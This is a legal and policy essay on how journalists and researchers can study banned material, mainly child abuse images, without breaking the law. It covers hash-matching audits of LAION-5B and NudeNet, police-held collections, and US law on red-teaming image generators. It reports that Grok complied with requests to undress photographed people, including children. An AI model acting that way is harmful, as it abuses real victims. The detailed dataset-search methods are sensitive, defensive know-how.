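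New Zealand's media disagreed about whether to examine the manifesto at all (RNZ's *Manifesto ban divides media* (2019)), so some editors may not have wanted a copy. The small number of news exemptions therefore does not prove that the scheme deterred reporters.

An official who grants permission could refuse people who want to criticise the government. Shanks granted exemptions to both applicants who wanted the manifesto so they could have his own ban reviewed, one of them before any news organisation received an exemption. The review board upheld the ban that August, according to RNZ's *Accused shooter's manifesto 'crosses the line'* (2019). Shanks's decisions are encouraging, but he was giving access to a document whose contents he had already judged. A police force might be less willing to approve an investigation into its own failures.

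When the office banned another attacker's manifesto, it promised journalists the same route (*White supremacist 'manifesto' banned*). The office does not always hand over a copy. The Classification Office (2026) confirmed in May that, at the coroner's inquiry into the Christchurch attack, the police keep control of the video at all times and lawyers may borrow the manifesto only on paper.

The scheme suits a reporter who wants to write about a known document, because each exemption covers a named publication. Matthews could not have named the images before he received them. To help someone in his position, an official would have to approve an investigation instead of a file, and limit how many files the reporter could open and what the reporter could do with them.

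### The French exception that did not save the ban

In June 2016, France made it an offence to visit terrorist websites habitually, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. The law made exceptions for research and for informing the public, according to Fox News' *France strikes down ban on consulting terrorist websites*. A man identified as David P., whom a court in Angers had sentenced to two years, challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether French laws are constitutional.

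The Council struck down the offence on 10 February 2017. It held that the authorities already had enough powers to monitor websites that incited terrorism and to act against people with a terrorist intention, The Independent reported. David P.'s lawyer complained that the law was vague and that many people would have to prove their good faith.

Parliament created a new version eighteen days later. It applied only to people who visited the sites without a legitimate reason and showed that they supported the sites' ideology. The text quoted in *Constitutional Review December 15 2017* (2018) gave examples of a legitimate reason: the normal exercise of a profession that informs the public, scientific research, collecting evidence for a court, and reporting the site to the authorities.

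David P. challenged this version too. In *Intervention volontaire*, a brief supporting him, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh objected that the law treated ordinary readers differently from people with a recognised reason to view the sites. On 15 December the Council struck the offence down again. Gogorza and de Lamy (2018) explain in *La seconde mort constitutionnelle du délit de consultation habituelle de sites terroristes* that the Council found the new version still violated freedom of expression because it was not necessary, suitable or proportionate. A member of the National Assembly later urged the government to bring the offence back in a form that met the Council's objections.

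The Council's main problem with the offence was that the French government had not persuaded it of the need to punish people for reading. A press exception could not solve that problem, because it protects reporters without justifying the ban or the punishment of other readers. Ohio's exemptions helped its law in *Osborne*, but the state also had strong reasons for the ban.

### Freelancers, bloggers and the definition of a journalist

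American courts have struggled for decades to decide who is a journalist, mostly in disputes about confidential sources. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let reporters withhold testimony from grand juries, partly because such a privilege would require judges to define who counted as a reporter, although press freedom belongs to the "lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a large publisher.

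Other courts and legislatures have tried to define who counts as a journalist. In *In re Madden* (1998), a federal appeal court asked whether the person was doing investigative reporting, was gathering news and had intended from the start to publish it. By 2000, 31 states had laws protecting journalists' sources, but their definitions differed (Calvert and Lyon). The table compares how a sincere freelancer and a sincere blogger would probably fare under some of these rules and under the exemptions for banned material.

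| Rule | What it requires | Freelancer with no commission | Unpaid blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Madden* test | Investigative reporting, with an intention to publish from the outset | Covered, if the court believes the intention | Covered, if the court believes the intention |
| Alaska's source law | Regular business of gathering news for a news organisation to publish | Probably covered, if they regularly sell stories | Probably not covered |
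| Colorado's source law | Being part of the mass media, or working for it as an employee or contractor | Doubtful | Covered only if the blog counts as mass media |
| French offence of 2017 | Normal exercise of a profession that informs the public, or another legitimate reason | Probably covered | Would probably need another legitimate reason |
| British terrorism law | Acting for the purposes of work as a journalist | Covered, if that was the purpose | Unclear |
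| New Zealand's scheme | Persuading the Classification Office in advance | Can apply | Can apply, and one has succeeded |

Rules based on employment are the easiest to apply, but they exclude people for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous a file is. A staff reporter can store a banned manual less securely than a blogger does. New Zealand's office gave the blogger permission on the same day as one of the news organisations and on similar terms. It could judge the blogger's plan for the document without deciding whether blogging is journalism.

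Rules based on purpose are fairer to freelancers, but freelancers have more difficulty proving their purpose than staff reporters do. A newspaper reporter usually has an editor who can confirm the assignment, whereas a freelancer may need months of research before any editor will commission the story. The law could reduce this disadvantage by giving weight to a dated statement made before the reporter obtains any files. In it, the reporter would set out the question, why the files are necessary and how they will be stored. A court would still need to compare the statement with what the reporter did, as it would with an academic's research plan.

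The statement would need to go to somebody independent of the story. Matthews met an FBI agent two days before he sent the four pictures but didn't mention what he was doing, and his silence counted against him at sentencing. But the FBI was one of his subjects, and agents who knew about his project could have changed how they behaved around him. A lawyer or a press organisation could have kept the statement without warning the people he was investigating.

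## Studying banned files without holding them

A researcher who never holds a banned file needs no exemption. She can compare hashes with an authorised body's list, send a program to run on a police collection and receive only the results, or examine files under supervision on government premises. In each case, someone with legal authority keeps the files. These methods have produced useful research on child abuse images, but researchers have to trust whoever holds the collection.

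### How hash matching works

A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture. Authorised bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation share their lists of hashes or let others check files against them.

A computer has to open a picture to compute its hash, so a researcher who downloads a million web images to check them may already possess any illegal ones among them. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studied harmful uses of technology, mostly avoided this problem by having Microsoft's computers fetch the pictures.

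### The search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The non-profit organisation LAION published it for AI research, and developers downloaded pictures through the links to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 someone outside Stanford told the Observatory that the list seemed to include abuse images and that nobody would act on it. Thiel began work in about September, and later described the search to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

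1. LAION had used a program to score how likely each image was to be sexual. Thiel's team selected links with high scores, and also used keywords.
2. The team sent the links to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline, examined the matches, discarded mistakes and classified the rest.
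4. LAION's dataset also included a numerical description of what each picture showed. The team looked for pictures whose descriptions resembled those of the confirmed images, which produced hundreds of thousands of new links to check.
5. Where PhotoDNA found no match, the team ran a classifier made by Thorn, a child safety organisation. It sent links to the most suspicious pictures to the Canadian centre.
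6. NCMEC supplied cryptographic hashes of known abuse images, and the team compared them with hashes already recorded in the dataset.

Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new ones that outside bodies had verified. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the study found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

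Stanford's researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The confirmation took place in Canada because the law there is more permissive. Its legitimate-purpose defence covers science and the administration of justice, so the centre's staff could look at the pictures. Bryce Westlake, an associate professor of justice studies, told 404 Media that he sends some of his research to Canadian colleagues for the same reason.

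The team came closest to possessing the images when it used the Thorn classifier. The classifier ran in a temporary cloud environment the team had set up, and it processed pictures that PhotoDNA had not recognised but that might still be illegal. The American offence requires knowledge, and the team did not yet know what any of these pictures showed. But a prosecutor might not accept that argument from someone who was deliberately looking for illegal pictures.

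About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. The pictures behind them may have been online when developers trained their models, but the team could not examine them. The search could also miss pictures that LAION's program had scored wrongly, and PhotoDNA cannot recognise an image that nobody has recorded. The report called its total a "significant undercount". Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times higher.

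### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 suspect links. LAION had recorded hashes of the original images in early 2023, so its staff could compare them with outside lists without opening any suspect links. LAION (2024) published the full results, which varied greatly from list to list.

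| Source of the hashes | Number supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel's study | 3,114 | 1,714 |

(The matches add up to more than 2,236, presumably because the lists overlap.)

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead, and says this shows that claims of many thousands are wrong. But the limit applies only to images on these lists, and the hashes could find only exact copies. An auditor who had only the Foundation's list would have found 18 links and might have thought the dataset almost clean. LAION's count is also not an independent check on Stanford's, because both relied on the Canadian centre's information.

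Once LAION published a cleaned version, anyone could compare it with the original to see which links had been removed. Thiel had warned that this would show people where to find the abuse images, so LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. Someone could still narrow a search by comparing the two versions, but they could have done much the same with the sexual content scores in the original dataset.

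LAION also complained that it learned of the study from the press, only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The objection is reasonable, since the links remained available in the meantime. But Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which could try to have the pictures themselves taken down.

Cleaning the list did not change the copies that other people had made or the models they had trained. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it. He also wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

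### The developer who lost his Google account

Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded a public AI dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images, and Google suspended his accounts. His report to a child safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (2025).

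The dataset was NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to develop software for detecting nudity. An academic file-sharing site had offered it since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims known to the centre or identified by others.

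Many others were exposed to the same risk as Russo. The centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of them closely and found that 13 had used the dataset itself. The researchers behind those projects may have held abuse images for years without knowing.

Criminal law would probably have protected Russo at first, because he did not know about the images. But Google was enforcing its own rules, so he could not make that argument in court, and a better exemption from criminal law would not have restored his accounts.

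Russo's legal position became riskier once he knew about the images. NudeNet contained far too many for the federal defence that protects people who promptly destroy or report one or two. Someone in his position who still had a copy on a computer would have to rely on prosecutors not to bring charges, even if they deleted it at once.

A hash check before the upload could have warned Russo, but he has complained that independent developers cannot get the detection tools that large companies use. Thiel already had access to PhotoDNA through his institute. It would be more efficient for the site that distributes a dataset to have an authorised body check it once than for each user to seek access to detection tools. The Canadian centre recommends that distributors take such steps, and that university ethics boards ask where researchers' data comes from.

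### Sending a program to a police collection

Hash matching can show that a dataset contains a known image, but someone has to run a program on the images themselves to learn what abuse images have in common or how well a new program recognises them.

Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing without Looking*, worked with Brazil's Federal Police to study banned pictures without holding them. They chose existing programs that detect faces, estimate ages, recognise objects and rooms, and score pictures for pornography. A police expert handled all the sensitive data and spot-checked the output at random. The pictures and the results for each one stayed on police servers, and the researchers received only charts that summarised the whole collection.

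The collection had 2,138 pictures, of which 836 counted as abuse images under its compilers' definition. Most of the children were white, although the most frequently reported victims of sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. Police experts thought most abuse images seized in Brazil came from abroad, which could explain the difference. The age estimator tended to guess ages higher than the labels. More than 170 pictures showed children but not their faces, so a program that relies on faces would miss them. These findings could help someone design a better detector without seeing the collection.

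The researchers also had to decide how much information could safely leave the police servers. They withheld detailed numerical descriptions of the pictures because someone might use them to generate new abuse images. LAION had published similar descriptions for its whole dataset, and Thiel's search depended on them. The Brazilian team did publish a few six-by-six-pixel patches of skin to illustrate its measure of skin tone. Nobody could identify a child from 36 pixels, but the patches were still fragments of the pictures, so an agreement to release only "results" needs to define that term.

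In Poland, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut went further and trained new classifiers on a hotline's images (*Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, 2024). They sent their programs to an isolated server and could see only overall results for the illegal material. The best classifier separated sexually explicit pictures from others with 90.17% accuracy on a collection of 7,688 images. The test was difficult because almost half of the non-explicit pictures contained nudity or mild erotica. The classifier does not decide whether a picture shows a child, which would require a separate program.

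The team could not look at the restricted pictures that the classifier got wrong, so it ran an early version on public photographs. That version wrongly flagged people with food near their mouths and scenes with a bed. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data helped. However, testing on public photographs reveals only the mistakes that also occur with lawful pictures. If the classifier regularly missed one kind of abuse image, the researchers might see a lower score without learning why.

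Another drawback of training on abuse images, according to Laranjeira and colleagues, is that researchers usually keep the resulting models private to protect the victims, so other scientists cannot examine them. Coelho, Ribeiro and Macedo (2025), in *Minimizing risk through minimizing model-data interaction*, propose training on lawful substitute tasks instead. Their example model recognises types of indoor scene, which can help to classify abuse images. They tested it on real abuse images but used none to train it. Such a model cannot have memorised a victim's picture, so there is less reason to keep it secret.

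Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to AI models. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to assess whether a model can produce abuse images. The test generates no such images, and all illegal data stays with authorised organisations. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) looks for signs of that ability in the weights of small add-ons to image generators. The second method still requires someone to hold the weights, unlike testing through a service that lets outsiders use a model but not copy it.

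### Examining files on government premises

Some researchers need to see the pictures themselves. Marcus Rogers and Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar of Purdue University in Indiana view them in a secure police building with surveillance cameras and a protected network. 404 Media reported that local police have deputised them, which gives them law enforcement status. Seigfried-Spellar studies hands, which often appear in abuse images and can help to identify people. Even so, she refuses to collect pictures of hands from online adult forums, because she cannot verify that everyone pictured is over 18.

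The Purdue researchers depend on the goodwill of their local police, but defendants in American criminal cases have a right to supervised access. The Adam Walsh Act created that right in 2006, when it stopped defendants from obtaining their own copies. Under the U.S. Code, a court must refuse a defendant's request to copy abuse images as long as the government makes them "reasonably available", which means giving the defendant, their lawyer and any prospective expert witness "ample opportunity" to examine the images at a government facility.

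Before the Act, prosecutors in Virginia had agreed to give David Knellinger a copy of his own hard drive, but they withdrew the offer when the new rule became law. In *United States v. Knellinger*, Hoppe argued for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which was not a party to the case, that the rule violated the rights to due process and effective legal help. Judge Payne rejected Knellinger's claim that the rule was unconstitutional.

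Courts have since had to decide how much access is ample. In a Kentucky case, the government offered an expert a private, unmonitored room as often as necessary and let him phone the defendant, but did not provide internet access. The court held that this was enough, according to *United States v. Hornback* (2010), a case note by the law firm K&L Gates. In another case, a federal appeals court held that access can be ample without being equal to the government's. The expert there had 14 months to examine the evidence and was comfortable with the conditions (K&L Gates, *United States v. Wright*).

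The government can also lose a dispute over access. In K&L Gates' *United States v. Jarman* (2012), a defence expert said that time limits and other restrictions at a government facility had kept her from doing her work. Prosecutors did not rebut her evidence, and the appeal court upheld an order to give the defence a copy of the drive. It added that inconvenience alone would not justify such an order. The risk of losing control of the evidence gives the government a reason to run its examination rooms properly, but a police force faces no similar risk if it gives a university researcher too little time.

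### The expert who made his own images

Supervised access covers only evidence that already exists. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, created new images for use in court, which cost him $300,000.

In 2004 Boland downloaded ordinary photographs of two girls, aged five and six, from a stock photo website. He altered them to show the girls in sexual acts and displayed them when he testified for defendants in Ohio and Oklahoma. He wanted to show that viewers could not tell whether such pictures showed a real child. When prosecutors in Oklahoma suggested he had broken the law, the judge said Boland had prepared the images "expressly at court order" but told him to delete them. Boland kept them and used them in two more cases.

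The FBI searched Boland's home, and in a 2007 agreement that deferred his prosecution, he admitted possessing child pornography. The girls' families then sued him. A trial judge dismissed their federal claims because it "would not be fair" to impose crushing damages for his testimony. *Doe Ex Rel. Lora v. Boland* (Sutton, 2011) reversed that decision on appeal because the federal statute has no exception for expert witnesses.

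Boland argued that a federal court had allowed him to make the images. But the Oklahoma judge had asked only for information about the cost, time and skill needed to produce virtual images. The judge made the remark about a court order after Boland had already created his images. Witnesses cannot be sued over their testimony, but the court held that this immunity did not cover files a witness had made beforehand.

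Ohio's exemption for genuine judicial purposes did not help Boland either. It protects people from state charges, not federal liability, and the court doubted that he had needed to use images of real children. A researcher in Ohio could likewise satisfy the state's exemption for studies and still commit a federal crime.

In 2012 the same court upheld damages of $150,000 for each girl, the minimum the statute allowed. Sutton (2012), in *Doe et al. v. Boland*, called this "tough medicine" and accepted that Boland had meant to help defendants, not hurt children. Boland had shown the pictures only in court, and both sides agreed that the girls did not know about them. But he could have made his point with an altered picture of an adult or with a virtual child. The decision would be much harder to defend if creating an illegal image had been the only way to show a jury something important. An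 expert who believes there is no other way should ask the court for explicit permission before making anything, although a judge may have no power to grant it.

### Where someone still has to look

Hash matching cannot replace people who examine new material. The Canadian centre checked NudeNet only for abuse images it had already recorded, so its total of nearly 680 may be too low. A classifier can pick out images that are probably new abuse material, as Thorn's did for Stanford, but someone with legal authority then has to look at them. Measuring how many images a classifier misses also requires a collection that people have already examined and labelled.

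Replication is also difficult. Another team repeating the Stanford study today would find more dead links and need the cooperation of the same organisations. Comparing studies of police collections is even harder. The Polish classifier scored 90.17%, while Laranjeira and colleagues cite a score of over 87% for a pornography detector tested on a Spanish police collection. The two programs were tested on different pictures under different definitions, so their scores can't be used to judge which is better. Police forces could solve part of this problem by running the same program on their own collections and publishing the results, without sending any pictures abroad.

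The organisation that holds the files is the hardest to check. Gutfeter and colleagues assumed that some of the hotline's labels were wrong, but could not find out which. Even honest experts often disagree about whether a teenager in a picture is under 18. If a police force is too quick to label doubtful pictures as abuse, a classifier trained on those labels will learn to do the same, and a test on the same collection will make it look accurate.

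A researcher could send some lawful pictures of her own along with the program, to confirm that the police had run it correctly. That would not reveal mistakes in the police labels, so a second authorised body would have to grade a random sample without seeing the first body's answers, and publish how often the two bodies disagreed. If the disagreements were serious, outside researchers should be able to examine the disputed pictures on the police's premises. A law could give them the "ample opportunity" that American defence experts have, and let a judge or another independent person decide whether the police had provided it.

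## Testing AI models for illegal output in the United States

If a test shows that an AI model can produce abuse images, the test has already created them on the tester's own computer. The tester therefore cannot avoid holding them, whereas a researcher who studies existing images can leave them with the police and send a program to examine them.

American federal law makes no exception for testing whether AI models produce illegal output. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the government could not punish a man for keeping certain AI-generated abuse images at home, but it left the charges of making and distributing them in place. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to protect good-faith testing with a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet set conditions. The hardest part of drafting one is deciding who should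 qualify.

### Which AI-generated images are illegal

An image's legality under federal law depends mainly on whether it shows a real child and whether it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

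| AI-generated image | Federal law that covers it | Constitutional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of an identifiable real child, such as an altered photograph | The child pornography offences | The Supreme Court did not rule on this ban in 2002, but said such images affect real children |
| Obscene image of a child who does not exist | The obscenity offence in section 1466A of Title 18 | The August 2026 ruling bars a charge of possessing it at home |
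| Realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist, if not obscene | The definition of child pornography includes images indistinguishable from a real child | The Supreme Court held in 2002 that such images are protected speech |

The last row would help few testers because sexually explicit images of children count as obscene with only narrow exceptions, according to the legal website Lawfare.

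Section 1466A covers a "visual depiction of any kind". In *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to review a conviction under the section for a hand-drawn cartoon. In June a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused children, according to the Justice Department (2026). He also had abuse images of real children. Neither case concerned a safety test, but they show that the offence is broad and that prosecutors use it against AI images.

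If an employee of an AI company tests a model and intentionally gets it to generate an obscene image of a child, she has produced that image even though the child does not exist, and the offence carries a minimum sentence of five years. The federal defence for people with fewer than three images covers possession, so it would not apply to this charge even if she reported the image immediately. If the image appeared unexpectedly during a lawful test, she did not knowingly produce it, and her main concern would be to report it promptly.

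The tester's purpose would probably not protect her. The court that rejected Larry Matthews's journalism defence was dealing with images of real children, so she could instead argue that her image has scientific value and is therefore not obscene. But a court might find that value in her report on the model rather than in the image. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) notes that obscenity is a judgement about context, not a property of the image. A lawyer could not tell her before the test whether a court would find the image obscene.

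A test carries some legal risk even if the model blocks it, because section 1466A also punishes attempts. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) treats directly prompting a model for abuse images as illegal in itself. If prosecuted, a tester who expected the model to refuse could argue that she never intended to produce anything.

She also cannot be sure which row of the table an image will fall into. Developers have trained some models on photographs of real children, and an output could resemble one of those children closely enough to identify the child.

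### The Anderegg ruling

Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sent such material to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed with the trial judge (Lee 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*).

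The decision combines two older ones. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects keeping obscene material at home, but *Osborne* excludes images of real children from that protection. Prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's images did not show a real child, so they needed another reason to override *Stanley*.

The four arguments for banning AI-generated abuse images were that offenders may use them to groom children, that they may make abuse seem normal, that a ban could shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators increasingly cannot tell the two kinds apart. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), when it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that were not obscene. The appeal judges had misgivings about applying that decision to current technology, but held that they had to follow it.

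The government also argued that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet, so the case concerned commerce as well as his home. The court replied that the films in the 1969 case had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

A researcher who tests a model alone at home in Wisconsin could probably use the ruling against a charge of keeping obscene images of invented children, but she could not use it against a charge of producing them, which prosecutors could bring on the same facts. A researcher who runs the same test on her employer's servers may not be able to use the ruling even against the possession charge, because the 1969 right depends on the privacy of the home. The Constitution therefore gives more protection to images kept at home, even though a company with locked servers and a review process is a safer place for them.

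The ruling also binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court may change the law. In a separate opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Lee and one colleague asked for the Supreme Court's guidance. They suggested an argument the government had not made: if developers train image generators on real abuse images, the market for AI images could increase demand for real ones. That argument would bring back the reasoning in *Osborne*, and the researcher in Wisconsin could lose her protection. Clay Calvert, who co-wrote the case for a press defence after Matthews's conviction, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, and in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) he argues for changing the obscenity exception.

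### What companies test and what they avoid

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concluded that legal risk was hindering tests for such material at mainstream AI companies. It drew on interviews with 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025. The interviewees included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims, so only some could speak about testing from experience.

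Later evidence supports the finding. Kale and colleagues write that developers either test with lawful subjects that stand in for illegal ones or avoid this kind of testing entirely. Thorn, the child safety organisation whose classifier helped in the search of LAION-5B, relies on partners with authority to store and review abuse images. When one of its programs performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to explain why. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith said the organisation would test more models itself if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

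Companies say little in public about their tests. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not explain how. Kale and colleagues read the public documentation for 14 well-known image and video generators. Five lacked the usual safety documentation, and only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed child abuse images. The other developers may have run tests without describing them, and fear of prosecution would give them a reason to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of them have tested.

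The Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, has published advice on testing within the current law. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies use lawful content and scenarios, involve legal experts, and decide in advance what staff should do if illegal content appears. Companies must report any such content to NCMEC or the relevant authority.

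A company that follows this advice may have to tell NCMEC that it has made an illegal image. NCMEC's standard form has a box marked "Generative AI", but Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers found that companies use it to mean different things. The Coalition has therefore written a template that identifies an image as the result of a test, with no ordinary suspect or victim. The template should keep police from looking for a child who does not exist, but it does not give the company immunity.

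According to Kale and colleagues, American police can lawfully generate abuse images to assess a model, but they may not have the money or expertise. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold the images but cannot generate them. AI companies have the expertise but generally cannot lawfully hold or generate the images.

### Pfefferkorn's safe harbour

On December 24, 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, could now edit images. Users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children, and it often complied. Less than three weeks later, Pfefferkorn (2026), in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, called on Congress to protect companies that test their models for such failures.

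She argues that companies should find out how people can misuse their models and then fix the problems, but that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Offenders do not limit their attempts, so testers who must stay within the law will miss some of what offenders find. Tens of millions of people use the main companies' models every day, and she told Mithani that the law should encourage those companies to make the models as safe as possible. She favors a short, narrowly written statute. When asked about her article's headline in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, she said that the solution might not be as easy as the headline suggested.

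The legal part of her case is strong, because a company that deliberately runs a direct test has no clear defence. It is less certain how much safer models would become. Mai and colleagues found no widely available lawful route for such tests in either the United States or England and Wales, where the new testing defence is not yet in operation, so there are no results from which to measure the benefit. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which offenders can alter after downloading. Better testing before release could help a developer decide whether to publish such a model, but it cannot improve copies that people already have.

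### Three objections

The most obvious worry is that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would exclude someone who makes images at home and calls it research after being arrested, but not an employee with a private motive. It would also exclude independent academics, who may be more willing than a company's own staff to publish unfavorable results.

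Employment is therefore a useful first condition, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about the test itself. A safe harbour could also require a written plan dated before the test, company-controlled storage and a complete log of what the tester did. An offender inside the company would struggle to explain images missing from the log or saved at home. Academics could qualify through a contract with the developer, but developers could refuse critics, so the law should also let a public body approve academics.

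A second objection is that a safe harbour would reward careless companies. Pfefferkorn says she has heard in Congress that safer testing would merely help "Big Tech", which deserves punishment. But a statute could protect only the creation and handling of test images, and not what a company does with the results. If a company learned that its model produces abuse images and released the model anyway, the test log would be good evidence against the company.

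Some companies may not want to test at all. The blog Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer, beyond preventing outright child abuse images. A safe harbour cannot make a company want to test, but it would remove the best excuse for not testing, which would make it fairer for Congress to require tests later. The blog also complains that AI companies often send this work to contractors in developing countries. An American statute would not protect those workers from prosecution in their own countries.

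The third objection is that nobody needs real abuse images to learn whether a model is dangerous. The Coalition says lawful tests still provide meaningful insight, though it accepts that legal limits reduce what testers can learn from them. Researchers have also proposed ways to assess a model without generating anything. These methods should come first, because they create no illegal images that someone would have to view, store or protect from theft.

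But someone has to check that the substitutes work. Mai and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that a team may get strong results on lawful material and still not know whether they apply to illegal material. Cleaning the training data does not remove the need for testing either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that a model could still depict a child wearing glasses after her team had filtered out about 94% of the training pictures of children. A few institutions could run direct tests to learn how reliable the substitutes are, and everyone else could then use the substitutes. This is a good argument for a narrow exemption, but a weak one for letting every developer routinely generate illegal images.

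### State exceptions and pending proposals

By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images, more than half of them passed since the start of 2024, according to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). A tester therefore usually has to consider state law as well as federal law.

Arkansas's law on possessing abuse images has an exception for adversarial testing. Mithani reports that several states have such exceptions but names only Arkansas. Mai and colleagues record no state testing exemption, possibly because they were looking for laws that let approved organisations test models, whereas an exception like Arkansas's can apply without approval.

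The Arkansas exception does not bind federal prosecutors, who enforce a separate federal law. A tester in Little Rock could satisfy the state exception and still face a federal charge for the same image, much as Ohio's exemption for judicial purposes failed to protect Dean Boland from federal liability. She could also be prosecuted in another state if her employer's servers were there. The exception reduces her risk by ruling out prosecution under Arkansas law, but a cautious company would still advise her not to run the test.

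Other states have passed laws against the tools themselves, and these affect testers differently:

- **Texas** prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing abuse images. A company that tests a general model does not have that intent.
- **Tennessee** makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed to create them. A researcher who downloads such a tool to study it could commit this offence before running any test.
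- **Minnesota** bars those who control a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. It also bars them from doing so on a user's behalf, which could matter to a tester who uses a real person's photograph.

OpenAI published a proposal in April 2026. It wants states to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse, preserve evidence, develop protective technology, and conduct safety research and red teaming. It also asks federal policymakers to give tests that produce images clear protection that involves the Justice Department. In the foreword, the state attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah called the plan as a whole a "meaningful step".

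In the same document, OpenAI asks states to clarify that trying to generate abuse images is a crime even if the model refuses. That would help prosecutors act against persistent offenders. But a state that adopted this proposal without the safe harbour would increase the legal risk to testers, whose job is to make such attempts. Legislators should pass both proposals together or write an exception for testers into the new offence.

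OpenAI's safe harbour would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. This addresses the objection about careless companies, but it may be too harsh on individual employees. A tester who forgot to delete a file on time might lose her protection and face a charge of producing the image, which carries a five-year minimum sentence. A fairer rule would remove protection from prosecution only for recklessness or bad faith, and would fine the company for ordinary negligence.

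Congress had not created any testing exemption by November 2026, when Mai and colleagues surveyed the law. According to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, the proposed act would require companies to tell NCMEC whether a reported image was made with AI, if that information was reasonably available. A company that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. The act would make reports about test images clearer, but it would not make the tests lawful.

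### Permission from the developer

Some researchers use "safe harbour" to mean an AI company's promise not to punish outsiders who test its products. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* after examining seven leading developers. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven offered full protection to outside researchers, and companies often restricted safety research in their terms of service or suspended people who reported flaws.

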